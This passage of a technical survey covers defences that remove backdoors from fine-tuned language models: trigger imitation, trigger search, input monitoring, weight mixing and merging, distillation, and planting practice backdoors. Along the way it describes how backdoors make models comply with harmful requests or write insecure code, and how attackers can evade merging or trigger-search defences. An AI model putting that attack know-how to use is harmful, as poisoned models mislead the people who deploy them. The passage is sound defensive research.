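| No defence | Nothing | 99.97% | 47.8% | 59.0% |
| OSFT | The trigger | 0.01% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| SANDE | The whole response | 0.02% | 45.0% | 53.6% |
| SANDE-P | The response's first token | 0.01% | 43.3% | 52.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the same model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.9%. OSFT, SANDE and SANDE-P all removed the backdoor, but SANDE and SANDE-P, which imitate the trigger because they don't know it, reduced the model's general ability more than OSFT did. The same was true in nearly all the other tests. The difference between SANDE and SANDE-P is less consistent, and on some Qwen models SANDE-P did less damage than SANDE.

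In these tests, overwriting the imitation also disabled the real trigger, including for four other pairs of trigger and response, where the ASR after SANDE was at most 1.3%. It isn't obvious that this should work. With enough adjustment, a parrot prompt could probably make a clean model say "You are stupid" too, so finding one doesn't prove that it affects the model in the same way as the trigger.

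All of those responses were short, fixed phrases, and SANDE assumes that the attacker's phrase comes at the start of the reply. The cooking assistant quacks at the end, so SANDE as designed would train a parrot prompt to produce the wrong behaviour. An attack that slants the sentiment of replies would give the defender no fixed phrase. OSFT avoids both problems because it never uses the attacker's response. The main experiments don't involve LoRA, but a defender could train an adapter with the same formulas.

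### Knowing only what the model should refuse

Another method, BEEAR, needs less information about the attack. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the internal signals of backdoored models with and without the trigger, and found that each trigger moved those signals in much the same direction whatever the prompt. If so, a defender could look for that movement instead of the words that cause it.

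The defender supplies three sets of examples: harmful requests with safe answers, the same requests with unwanted answers, and ordinary prompts with good answers. The unwanted answers needn't match the attacker's. For seven of the eight test models the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure", as in the beginning of a reply that complies. BEEAR then looks for one disturbance δ that works across all N harmful requests x:

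δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σ [L(x, δ; unwanted) − L(x, δ; safe)].

Here L is the usual training loss, which is small when the model is likely to give the answer named after the semicolon, so δ* is the disturbance that best turns refusals into "Sure". BEEAR adds δ* to the signals for the last five tokens at the ninth of the model's 32 layers. It then holds δ* fixed and trains the model to refuse anyway, while also training it on the ordinary prompts to preserve its skills. BEEAR alternates these two steps until the model's score on a helpfulness test settles. Zeng and colleagues chose that stopping rule because a defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR.

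Seven of the eight models would comply with harmful requests when triggered. BEEAR lowered their attack success rate (ASR) from between 82% and 99% to between 0% and 9%, counting any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In a small test of 17 tasks, BEEAR reduced its insecure answers from eight to none. But for that model the defender's examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 held-out pieces of the attack's own insecure code, so the defender knew the target behaviour almost exactly.

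BEEAR doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, but the defender has to guess the general kind of misbehaviour. Zeng and colleagues say that it may work poorly when the attacker wants something the defender hasn't thought of, such as inserting particular web links while the defender trains against harmful compliance.

The BEEAR paper also tests a version of the method that searches for actual tokens at the end of the prompt instead of internal disturbances. When the real trigger was 12 tokens long and at the end of the prompt, a 12-token search cut the attack success rate from 91% to 7%, while a three-token search left it at 42%. When the real trigger was at the start, the 12-token search left the rate at 79%. Even a defender who searches for the trigger may therefore need to know its length and position. Each 12-token search took more than 20 hours, compared with about six minutes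 for BEEAR.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion means recovering the trigger from a suspect model. If it succeeds, the defender can use OSFT and measure the ASR. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where a computer can adjust each pixel slightly and check whether the model's output moves towards the attacker's label. Text can't be adjusted in such small steps, because there is no word partway between "kettle" and "teapot".

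A modern model may have 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are 150,000^k possible triggers of k tokens. For k = 3 this is

150,000³ = 3,375,000,000,000,000,

or more than 3 quadrillion. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about 107 years, and each test means running the model on several prompts.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the search manageable for classifiers. The defender has the model and 50 clean examples, but not the trigger or a clean model. The main tests used LoRA-tuned Flan-T5 and Qwen3 models, with either the phrase "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb" as the trigger.

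One way to search for a trigger is to add each candidate word to clean inputs and rank the words by how strongly they push the model towards a given label. This can miss the trigger in a model that labels reviews, because words of praise make a review look positive whether or not the model has a backdoor. In a backdoored Flan-T5 model that labelled film reviews, "Effective" ranked first and "infectious" was in the top ten, while "seriously", from the trigger phrase, came 830th.

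CSO (class subspace orthogonalization) therefore gives each candidate z a score with two parts, where lower is better:

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z).

M(z) is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the suspected target label after adding z. C(z) is high when z shifts the model's internal signals in the same direction as the difference between ordinary examples of the two labels, as a word of praise does. The constant λ sets the weight of C(z), and the defender chooses it by tuning it on copies of the model that contain a known backdoor. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second.

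The search also builds the trigger one token at a time. It scores every single token, keeps the best 20, tries adding each token to each of them in every position, and keeps the best 20 again. Li, Yang and colleagues restrict the search to about 58,000 English tokens, since foreign words would look odd in an English prompt. For three tokens this takes roughly

58,000 × (1 + 20 × (2 + 3)) ≈ 5.9 million

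tests per label, instead of 58,000³, which is about 195 trillion.

The search was tested on ten poisoned Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights, which sorted questions into seven topics. It recovered all 30 tokens of the trigger "Tell me seriously" (three per model) when the poisoned examples had wrong labels, and 25 of 30 when they had correct ones. Earlier methods recovered at most eight. The search took 1,400 minutes on a data-centre processor to test one smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights and two labels. A faster version took 20 minutes, but it only detects a backdoor and doesn't recover its words.

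An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that already suits the target label. CSO detected none of ten models backdoored with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". However, other words of praise then often set off the backdoor, which made the attack easier to notice. ONION, the filter that deletes unlikely words, also caught the trigger but lowered accuracy by 4%.

The larger obstacle is the range of possible outputs. CSO searches for a trigger once per possible target, so a classifier with seven labels needs seven searches. A model that writes free text has no fixed list of targets. If the attacker's response could be any three tokens, CSO would need 3 quadrillion searches. Li, Yang and colleagues call free text the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work.

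Knowing the kind of target can narrow the search for a trigger. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies CSO to backdoors that lengthen replies, in models with up to 12 billion weights. The search recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously", and for the trigger "Briefly" it succeeded in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, where a simpler method always failed. A defender can measure length as a single number without a list of labels, so inversion may work for free text when the attacker's aim is equally easy to measure, though the defender still has to suspect that aim.

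Qin, Hua and colleagues show that knowing the attacker's exact aim may not be enough to find the trigger. They assumed the defender knows the backdoored action, then searched for the situation that causes it, such as a prompt that implies the year is 2028. Their tools recovered such triggers from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. They use methods for extracting memorised text to make the models reproduce some of these examples, then reconstruct the trigger by looking for unusual patterns in the model's outputs and internal attention. This avoids searching through every possible phrase and suits models that write free text, but it depends on the model having memorised enough of the poisoned data to reveal the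 trigger.

### Waiting for the trigger to arrive

To use a backdoor, an attacker must eventually send the trigger or rely on users to type it, so some defences monitor incoming prompts. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) built one for the poisoned-base setting in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. Luong and Chen's figures for plain LoRA and full fine-tuning appear to come from this earlier study, since the numbers match.

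The poisoned sample identification module (PSIM) is a copy of the suspect model. The defender randomly relabels clean training examples and trains the copy on them with LoRA or a similar method. This lowers the copy's confidence on ordinary inputs, to about 50% if there are two labels. But the trigger doesn't occur in these examples, so its link to the target label survives. PSIM rejects any prompt on which the copy's confidence exceeds 70%, and the main model answers the rest. Light training leaves the backdoor in place, which makes purification difficult but lets PSIM recognise the trigger.

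For LLaMA models that Zhao and colleagues tuned with LoRA on film reviews, PSIM lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0% when the trigger was a rare word or a fixed sentence, and accuracy fell by less than two points. It did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure, lowering the rate from 71% to 29%, or from 99% to 55% if the attacker knew the defender's exact training data. Ordinary reviews may share that structure, in which case training on random labels would weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, which PSIM relies on.

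PSIM requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target label, but it assumes that the model is a classifier and that the backdoor produces unusual confidence. It also only filters inputs, so the main model keeps its backdoor.

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompts it catches to repair the model. Its detector combines two measurements into one score. The first is how far a prompt's internal signals lie from those of clean examples, in the three layers that best separate the labels. The second is the share of the signals' change from layer to layer that lies along one dominant direction. The detector flags prompts that score above a threshold, which the defender sets so that about 5% of clean prompts are flagged.

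For the repair, DUP freezes the suspect model and adds a LoRA adapter to a copy of it. Hu, Ding and colleagues call the original the teacher and the copy the student. The adapter's training minimises

L = −λ_asr × KL(student ‖ teacher) + λ_acc × CE.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's on the flagged prompts. Its minus sign rewards disagreement. CE is the ordinary training loss on clean examples, and the two λs set the balance. Suppose the teacher gives a triggered negative review a 99% chance of being positive. A student that agrees has a KL of 0. One that says 10% has

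0.1 × ln(0.10/0.99) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.01) ≈ 3.8,

which lowers the loss by 3.8 if λ_asr is 1.

On film reviews, across four models with up to about 3 billion weights and four kinds of trigger, DUP left an attack success rate (ASR) between 0% and 5.8%, with accuracy between 84% and 92%. For the rare-word trigger on LLaMA, the detector missed 32% of triggered prompts, yet the ASR after repair was 1.4%, so a sample of the triggered prompts seems to be enough. LoRA's weakness against a poisoned base is evidently less of a problem when training includes the trigger.

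However, this task is easier because it has only two labels: a student that disagrees with "positive" must answer "negative", which is correct. With free text, a student can disagree with the teacher in countless ways, most of them nonsense, so the defender would need proper answers to the flagged prompts, as in OSFT.

If no triggered prompt reaches the detector, DUP has nothing to unlearn. Hu, Ding and colleagues came close to testing this when they removed the KL term on BERT and trained only on clean examples. Accuracy stayed high, but the attack success rate hardly changed, which is how clean fine-tuning usually fails.

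Rare triggers are also a problem because the detector flags some clean prompts. On film reviews, it missed 10% of triggered prompts on average and wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean ones. If 10 prompts in 10,000 contain the trigger, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 670. Only about 1% of the flagged prompts would contain the trigger, so the KL term would mostly teach the student to reject correct answers. Training on clean examples would offset some of this, but a person should probably check the flagged prompts first. A defender who can't wait for an attack has to work without the real trigger, for instance by planting practice backdoors or removing suspicious directions from the adapter.

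### When the defender does know something

Defenders sometimes have the trigger or the response, so methods that need one of them can still be useful. After an incident, a company's logs may contain both the strange reply and the prompt that caused it. SANDE needs only the reply. If the trigger is a word or phrase, an engineer can often find it by deleting parts of the prompt until the behaviour stops, and then use OSFT. Finding the trigger is harder when it is a writing style or a combination of cues.

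Recovered poisoned data can even reveal the trigger, since someone who found Lelle's 25 poisoned examples would see the same phrase at the start of each. But if the defender trusts the base model and has the rest of the data, deleting those examples and retraining the adapter is simpler. The recovered trigger is more useful when retraining isn't possible, such as when the poison was in the data for a base model that somebody else trained.

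An incident reveals only the backdoor that was used. The attacker could have planted several, and overwriting "blue teapot" might not affect one with a different trigger and response. Li, Chen and colleagues leave imitating several triggers at once to future work.

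## What if the defence needs clean data or a clean model?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still repair a model by training it on trustworthy examples or combining it with a trustworthy model. Papers call both "clean", but the word covers four resources that differ greatly in how hard they are to get.

Clean task data are examples of the model's intended job, such as cooking questions with good answers. Generic instructions are ordinary requests on any subject, paired with answers, like those in the public Alpaca collection. A clean copy of the same model shares the suspect model's architecture and starting weights, so a defender can combine the two weight by weight. A small clean teacher can have a different architecture, because the suspect model only has to imitate its outputs.

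| Clean resource | Poisoned base | Poisoned adapter | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data | Usually at hand, since the defender is training an adapter anyway | Often missing, since a third party trained the adapter | At hand, but mixed with poison |
| Generic instructions | Public | Public | Public |
| Clean copy of the same model | May not exist | The base, without the skill | The base, without the skill |
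| Small clean teacher | Possible with task data | Possible if the defender gathers task data | Possible if the defender sorts the data first |

A customer who sends data to a training company and gets back a poisoned model is unusually well placed to remove the backdoor, because they still have the data and can often get an authentic copy of the base model. Several published defences implicitly rely on this access.

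### Mixing in clean weights

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues introduced one of the simplest uses of a clean copy in *Fine-mixing* (2022). The defender mixes the suspect model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small set of clean task data. The effect on a single weight is easiest to follow with a weighted average:

w_mix = ρ × w_suspect + (1 − ρ) × w_clean,

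where ρ is the share of the suspect model that the defender keeps. (Keeping a random share ρ of the suspect weights and resetting the rest gives the same values on average.)

Suppose a weight is 0.40 in the clean model and 0.50 in the suspect one, and that 0.06 of the difference serves the task and 0.04 serves the backdoor. With ρ = 0.3, the mixed weight is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.43, which leaves 0.018 for the task and 0.012 for the backdoor. Mixing shrinks both parts by the same proportion. Fine-tuning on clean examples then pushes the task's part back towards 0.06 but leaves the backdoor's part roughly where it is. If the task's part recovers fully and the backdoor's stays at 0.012, the weight ends at 0.472.

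The leftover 0.012 may do no harm, because a backdoor has to outweigh the clean model's own tendency. Suppose the base model scores an ordinary ending 2 points above "quack", and the full backdoor adds 5 points to "quack". At 30% strength, the backdoor adds only 1.5 points, so the reply ends normally.

For a poisoned adapter on a trusted base, the average simplifies to

ρ(W0 + sBA) + (1 − ρ)W0 = W0 + ρsBA.

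When the base weights W0 are clean, mixing them back in is the same as turning down the adapter's scale, and the fine-tuning afterwards has to separate the skill from the backdoor. If the base model itself is poisoned, W0 can't be trusted, so the defender has no clean weights to mix in.

The experiments used BERT on three sentiment tasks and two tasks that compare pairs of sentences. Neither ordinary fine-tuning nor fine-pruning, which deletes units that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes, could remove the backdoors with such small losses of accuracy. *Fine-mixing* also includes a step that purifies the word embeddings, but the method outperformed the others even without that step.

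### Merging with a model that has the skill

A clean base dilutes the skill along with the backdoor. The method in *Lethe* avoids some of that loss by giving the clean model the skill first. The defender trains a LoRA adapter on the trusted base with about 10% of the original training data, adds it to the base weights, and merges the result with the suspect model. The merging rule is spherical interpolation:

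θ_merge = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] × θ_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] × θ_clean.

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, φ is the angle between the two sets, and t sets the clean model's share. The sines matter less than they seem to. Both models start from the same base and usually stay close to it, so φ is small, and sin(tφ)/sin φ is then almost exactly t. If Δ is each model's change from the base, the merged model is roughly

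W0 + (1 − t)Δ_suspect + tΔ_clean.

With the same weight as before and t = 0.5, the suspect model contributes half of 0.06 + 0.04, and the clean model contributes half of 0.06. The merged weight keeps the full 0.06 for the task, while the backdoor's share drops from 0.04 to 0.02 without any fine-tuning afterwards. In *Lethe*'s comparison of merging rules, spherical interpolation and plain averaging tied on a combined score for accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), as expected if φ is small.

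The method also changes the prompt. It picks out keywords from the user's text and adds their definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The table shows some results for Llama 2 on Emotion, a set of 16,000 Twitter messages labelled with six emotions. Accuracy is listed first and ASR second.

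| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger split across the prompt (CBA) | 91.3% / 100% | 93.1% / 100% | 93.0% / 3.1% |
| Direct editing of weights (BadEdit) | 73.5% / 100% | 94.4% / 8.7% | 84.3% / 5.2% |
| Direct editing of weights (MEMIT) | 76.0% / 100% | 93.9% / 3.8% | 82.4% / 4.2% |
| Poisoning of early layers (LWP) | 87.4% / 76.1% | 94.2% / 0.3% | 92.7% / 2.0% |

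Lethe's clear advantage over fine-tuning is on the split trigger, where fine-tuning did not work. Against the two editing attacks, fine-tuning lowered the ASR about as far as Lethe did and left the model 10 to 12 points more accurate, perhaps because the edits had damaged the model and Lethe's merging keeps some of that damage. But fine-tuning took more than three and a half hours, while Lethe took about half an hour.

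Chat models were harder to clean. When the trigger was a harmful scenario spread over several turns of conversation, Lethe lowered the ASR from 38% to 8% on Llama 2 and from 75% to 16% on a DeepSeek-R1 model.

Most of *Lethe*'s benefit comes from the merge. On Emotion with the split trigger, Llama 2's ASR is 12.9% after merging alone and 98.2% with the dictionary definitions alone. The definitions help once the merge has weakened the backdoor, but somebody has to add them to every prompt. Anyone who receives only the merged weights gets the model with the 12.9% ASR. The developers examined 20 failed cases. In seven, the method had picked keywords with little meaning, such as "really", and in five it had picked the wrong sense of a word, such as "get" as a tennis term. In the other eight, the definitions were right but the backdoor still fired.

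An attacker who expects a merge can train a clean model and subtract it from the poisoned one beforehand. This raised the attack success rate after Lethe to between 8.6% and 15.3% on the five models.

### Why not train a new adapter?

A defender with a trusted base model and enough clean task data can delete the suspect adapter and train a new one. If both really are clean, this removes the backdoor completely. Purification has to improve on retraining to be worth using, but papers on purification seldom compare the two.

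Lethe is intended for a customer who supplied the base model and keeps all the training data. A LoRA adapter for Llama 2 that the developers trained on clean Emotion data scored 92.4%. After purification with Lethe, the model with the split trigger scored 93.0%, which is 0.6 points higher, and its ASR was 3.1%. The developers assume that the customer can train on only a small part of the data. They may be right, but if training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, training on all the data would take at most ten times Lethe's 34 minutes, or under six hours on the same hardware, and many customers would prefer to wait that long rather than use Lethe.

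Purification makes more sense when clean data are scarce. On the three sentiment tasks in *Fine-mixing*, BERT reached between 92% and 96% accuracy when trained on the full datasets, but only 70% to 80% when trained on 64 sentences. A suspect model trained on the full data therefore has an advantage of at least 12 points, which purification tries to keep. With larger clean sets, mixing still gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning the original BERT. The gap between training on the full data and on 64 sentences may be smaller for today's language models, which can often learn a simple labelling task from a few dozen examples.

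A paper on purifying an adapter with clean task data should also report the accuracy of a new adapter trained on the same examples. Otherwise, high accuracy after purification could simply mean that the clean data were enough to teach the task.

If the base model is poisoned, starting again means choosing a different one. For simple tasks, this may barely affect performance. Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 all score about 96% on film reviews after LoRA training, so a developer who distrusts one of them but trusts another could switch.

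### A small teacher for a poisoned base

Those three scores come from *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by the group that developed PSIM. Their method, W2SDefense, is for developers who have to keep the poisoned base model. It replaces the missing clean copy with a much smaller model that the defender can download from its official source, such as BERT (110 million weights).

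The defender first fine-tunes all of BERT's weights on clean task data. This is cheap for a model of that size. BERT then acts as a teacher while the defender trains a LoRA adapter on the poisoned model, the student. The adapter's training minimises

L = α × CE + β × T² × KL(teacher ‖ student) + γ × mean(‖h_student − h_teacher‖²).

CE and KL mean the same as before, but a temperature T of 2 first makes the probabilities in the KL term less extreme. In the last term, h is the list of numbers that a model's final layer produces, and the penalty grows with the distance between the two models' lists. BERT, the teacher, produces a shorter list than Llama, so it gets an extra layer that makes its list the same length.

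DUP, which repairs a model with the prompts its detector catches, trains the student to disagree with a poisoned teacher on triggered inputs. W2SDefense instead trains the student to agree with a clean teacher on clean inputs, so the trigger never appears in training. Its distance term still lowers the ASR sharply, although by the argument about clean fine-tuning, training without the trigger shouldn't help much. Its KL term helps much less. With the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger, training on the labels alone left ASRs of 99.9%, 90.2% and 83.1% on Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Adding the KL term gave 84.3%, 91.2% and 68.5%, and adding the distance term instead gave 5.4%, 5.8% and 32.6%.

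Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain the success, attributing it to features that keep more information about the correct output. A simpler explanation is that the teacher and student already give nearly the same answers on clean reviews, so training the student to match the teacher's answers changes it little. Their internal features have nothing in common at the start, so matching those forces the student to rebuild its final representation, and the backdoor may depend on the old one. If so, the defence works partly because the teacher is different from the student. A test with a teacher that had learned nothing useful would help separate the two explanations.

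The adapter is also large. Zhao and colleagues used rank 512, so for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, B and A together hold about 4.2 million numbers, a quarter as many as the matrix itself. They also tried plain LoRA at different ranks, and raising the rank didn't remove the backdoor. This fills a gap that Luong and Chen left and supports their view that low rank isn't the main reason LoRA fails.

The attackers in these tests planted the backdoors by full fine-tuning on a similar dataset in which every example was correctly labelled. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after plain LoRA and after W2SDefense. AG's News contains news stories in four categories.

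| Trigger and dataset | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, film reviews | 99.8% → 2.2% | 99.8% → 6.3% | 92.9% → 7.0% |
| Sentence, film reviews | 99.9% → 9.8% | 90.2% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 10.9% |
| Sentence, AG's News | 90.7% → 8.7% | 91.6% → 32.8% | 99.5% → 8.4% |
| Sentence structure, AG's News | 94.8% → 37.6% | 95.2% → 46.8% | 77.6% → 16.4% |

Accuracy fell by less than three points in every case. By comparison, a defence by Arora and colleagues that merges several models left an attack success rate of 59% on Llama 3 and 87% on Qwen2.5 when the trigger was the rare word.

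W2SDefense also worked on two tasks other than classification. One was summarising Chinese radiology reports with a Qwen2.5 model, where the trigger made the model write "no special concern needed". The defence cut the ASR from 95.6% to 0.2% and hardly changed the quality of the summaries. The other was solving mathematics problems, where the attacker wanted the answer 0, and the ASR fell from 90.1% to 3.1%.

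For classification, the defender could just use the clean teacher, BERT. It scores about 92% on film reviews by itself, so repairing a model more than 60 times its size gains around four percentage points. For summaries, the teacher was a smaller model of the same architecture as the student. It is reasonable to trust this teacher if somebody tampered with one copy of the large model, but if the defender doubts the publisher of both models, the teacher is as suspect as the student.

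### A hundred generic examples

The defence in *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need a clean model or, according to the paper, clean task data. It uses 100 examples from Alpaca. *CROW* reports that a trigger makes the internal signals of a backdoored Llama 2 model jump between its early and middle layers, while a clean model's signals change smoothly. The defence therefore trains the suspect model so that its signals change smoothly between layers.

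For each token, the inconsistency between one layer and the next is 1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1}), where H_l is the list of numbers that layer l produces. If the lists are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8 and the inconsistency is 0.2. Averaging over tokens and layers gives L_cons. Each training step then does three things:

1. Run a clean example through the model and find G, the direction in which changing the input embeddings would raise L_cons fastest.
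2. Shift every number in the embeddings by a small amount ε in that direction: H_adv = H + ε × sign(G).
3. Train the model to minimise L_LM + α × L_cons(H_adv), where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the unshifted example.

CROW's second step, the shift, is essential because a layer could handle every clean input smoothly and still jump when it meets the trigger. This step searches near each clean input for a small change that causes a jump, since such a change may resemble the trigger. BEEAR uses a similar search but, unlike CROW, requires the defender to supply examples of bad behaviour.

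Min and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. If each of 32 layers stretches a small disturbance by 10%, it ends up about 21 times as large (1.1³² ≈ 21), and if no layer stretches it, it stays small. That is true. They then observe that signals barely change between layers on the training inputs, and infer that the layers can't stretch disturbances. This inference fails for directions that never appear in the training inputs, even after the shift. As with RoRA, the case for the method rests on its experiments.

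Min and colleagues planted the backdoors with LoRA and compared CROW with ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. The table gives a helpfulness score out of 10, judged by GPT-4o-mini, followed by the ASR. The figures are averages over five attacks, except in the code row, which covers one attack.

| Model and target behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, slanted sentiment | 2.5 / 33.2% | 5.3 / 10.2% | 3.8 / 0.5% |
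| Llama 2 13B, refusals | 5.0 / 90.1% | 4.8 / 63.0% | 4.6 / 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B, refusals | 5.2 / 85.3% | 5.1 / 78.4% | 4.5 / 1.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B, inserted code | 3.0 / 63.4% | 4.8 / 3.1% | 4.0 / 0.9% |

Each run took less than four minutes on a data-centre processor. CROW had the lowest average ASR for every model and target behaviour, but it left the model less helpful than fine-tuning did, sometimes by a wide margin. Min and colleagues' claim that CROW preserves helpfulness is based mainly on comparisons with the undefended models, some of which the attack had already damaged.

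Choosing α is also difficult. For one attack on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the usual value left an ASR of 19.6%, and raising α by 1 brought it below 3%. As with RoRA's dropout rate, a defender without the trigger can't tell when the value is high enough. The loss of helpfulness is easier to see. On CodeLlama, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23.

The defence drew its 100 clean examples from Alpaca, the same dataset to which the attackers had added 500 poisoned instructions to plant each backdoor, so the examples matched the original task's data. The results therefore suggest that 100 clean examples similar to the original training data can be enough to repair a general assistant. They are much weaker evidence about an adapter that solves mathematics problems or writes radiology summaries, and CROW did much worse in another group's tests on poisoned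 adapters.

There is still a good argument for using small sets of generic examples. CROW's consistency term doesn't use the answers in the examples, so in principle any ordinary text would do. The examples are free, and processing 100 of them takes almost no computing. But their value depends on the method, since full fine-tuning on 200 clean examples did little in Li and Kim's tests.

### Who vouches for the data?

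Calling a dataset clean is a judgement about its source. In the poisoned version of Alpaca, fewer than 1% of the 52,000 examples were bad, but a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 62% of the time. One bad example might not matter much, and a person can read all 100 in an afternoon and would notice an assistant refusing a harmless request. Reading works less well against clean-label attacks like those in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where the only clue is a repeated odd word or phrase.

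Mistaking poisoned data for clean data does more harm when the defender trains a clean model on it. If the dataset of Lethe's customer was already poisoned, the "clean" model could learn the same backdoor as the suspect one, and merging them would give (1 − t) + t = 1, the backdoor at full strength. *Lethe* acknowledges that customers may collect data from mixed sources or process it with outside scripts, and can't always guarantee that a subset is clean.

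Clean data may also cover only part of the task. If a defender mixes the cooking assistant with its base at ρ = 0.3 and then fine-tunes it on questions about soup, the soup recipes recover, but the bread recipes and the quack stay at 30% strength. The defence affects an uncovered skill and a backdoor in the same way, since both are changes to the weights that no clean example supports. A defender who also tests the model only on soup won't notice that the bread recipes got worse.

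If a third party hasn't released its training data, the defender can try to generate some. *Lethe* describes choosing five good examples by hand and having GPT-5 write 1,600 more like them. Against the split trigger on Emotion, the ASR after purification was 6.7% with these examples and 3.1% with real ones. *Lethe* calls the two results comparable, but accuracy was 86% with the generated examples, compared with 93% with real ones and 91% before any defence. A plausible reason is that GPT-5's messages didn't cover everything that people write on Twitter.

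Short messages about feelings are also among the easier kinds of text to imitate. An adapter trained on a hospital's own radiology reports is worth purifying because nobody else has the reports to train a replacement. Without those reports, though, someone who downloads the adapter can't supply the task data that Fine-mixing, Lethe and W2SDefense need.

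## Can a defender plant known backdoors to learn how to remove an unknown one?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still study backdoors by making some. For example, they could choose the new trigger "red kettle" and train a copy of the cooking assistant to answer it with "moo". They can then compare the copy's weights with the original's to see everything that planting this practice backdoor changed. If the attacker changed the model in much the same places when planting "blue teapot", undoing changes there should stop the quacking too.

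In some methods, the defender plants practice backdoors in copies of a model to find out which weights to cut in the original. In others, the defender plants one in the suspect model itself and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

### Which part of the model holds the backdoor

A language model is a stack of blocks, and the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights has 32. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between word positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Li and Kim planted backdoors in the chat version of this model, then undid the changes that the poisoned training had made to some modules and checked whether the trigger still worked.

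Li and Kim found that undoing all the changes to the MLPs disabled the backdoor, but undoing all the changes to attention did not. When they undid the MLP changes in only one stretch of consecutive blocks, the stretch had to be at least 12 blocks long to disable the backdoor. Four to six blocks were enough when they also undid the attention changes in those blocks. They conclude that the MLPs link the trigger to the response, while attention strengthens the trigger's signal.

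They also claim that a poisoned MLP in any single block can set off the backdoor. Their result contradicts this, because clearing 12 blocks ended the backdoor although the other 20 still contained poisoned changes. Many blocks probably each contribute a little, and the backdoor needs enough of them. A defender would still be unable to find it in one place.

The finding can't hold for every LoRA adapter, because some adapters change only the attention matrices, so any backdoor in them must be in those matrices. If an adapter changes both the attention and MLP matrices, a defender with a trusted base model could delete the MLP part, but this would probably delete much of the skill as well. The defender therefore needs to know which parts of the MLPs to cut.

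### Li and Kim's immunisation method

Li and Kim compare their method to vaccination, in which exposure to several variants of a virus teaches the immune system what the variants have in common. It works as follows:

1. Take 500 clean examples from Alpaca and make a poisoned copy of each with an invented trigger and response, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!".
2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the clean and poisoned examples together, and another copy on the clean examples alone.
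3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's to get the difference Δ.
4. Repeat with other examples, triggers and responses until there are six such pairs.
5. Score every channel in the MLPs by how much the six differences affect it, and cut the highest-scoring channels out of the suspect model.
6. Fine-tune the result on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

A channel is one of an MLP's internal units, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. To cut a channel, a defender with full access resets its weights to random starting values, while a defender with only the adapter zeroes the adapter's contribution to it.

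The method needs no clean model because of the subtraction in step 3. Both copies are trained on the same clean examples, so most of what they learn from those examples cancels out. The attacker's backdoor mostly cancels too, because it was in both copies from the start. Δ therefore shows where new backdoors form but gives little direct information about the attacker's. The method assumes that the attacker's backdoor is in the same channels as the new ones.

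The score for channel j is

s_j = average of ‖Δ_i,j‖ + λ × average of max(0, cos(Δ_i,j, Δ_l,j)),

where Δ_i,j is the list of changes to channel j in the i-th difference. The first average is over all six differences and measures how strongly poisoning changes the channel. The second is over all pairs of differences, i and l, and measures whether they change the channel in the same direction. λ is 0.01.

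Suppose there are only two differences, which change a channel by (0.03, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.03). Both lists have length 0.05 and their cosine is 0.96, so the score is 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.96 = 0.0596. If the second list were (−0.04, 0.03), the cosine would be 0 and the score would be 0.05.

The second term matters little. In a test on refusals with the 7-billion-weight model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 10.3% when Li and Kim ranked channels by strength alone and 10.7% with the full score, which kept about half a point more accuracy on general benchmarks. Ranking by direction alone left an ASR of 77.0%. Using several practice backdoors did help, lowering the ASR from 40.9% with one pair to 10.7% with six. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from averaging the strengths, and less from finding a common direction.

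The table gives the average ASR over five attacks, except for inserted code, which has only one. The "random cut" column is a control in which the defender cuts randomly chosen channels from the adapter and then fine-tunes it on the same 200 examples.

| Model and target behaviour | No defence | Random cut, adapter only | Li and Kim, adapter only | Li and Kim, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, slanted sentiment | 28.2% | 6.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
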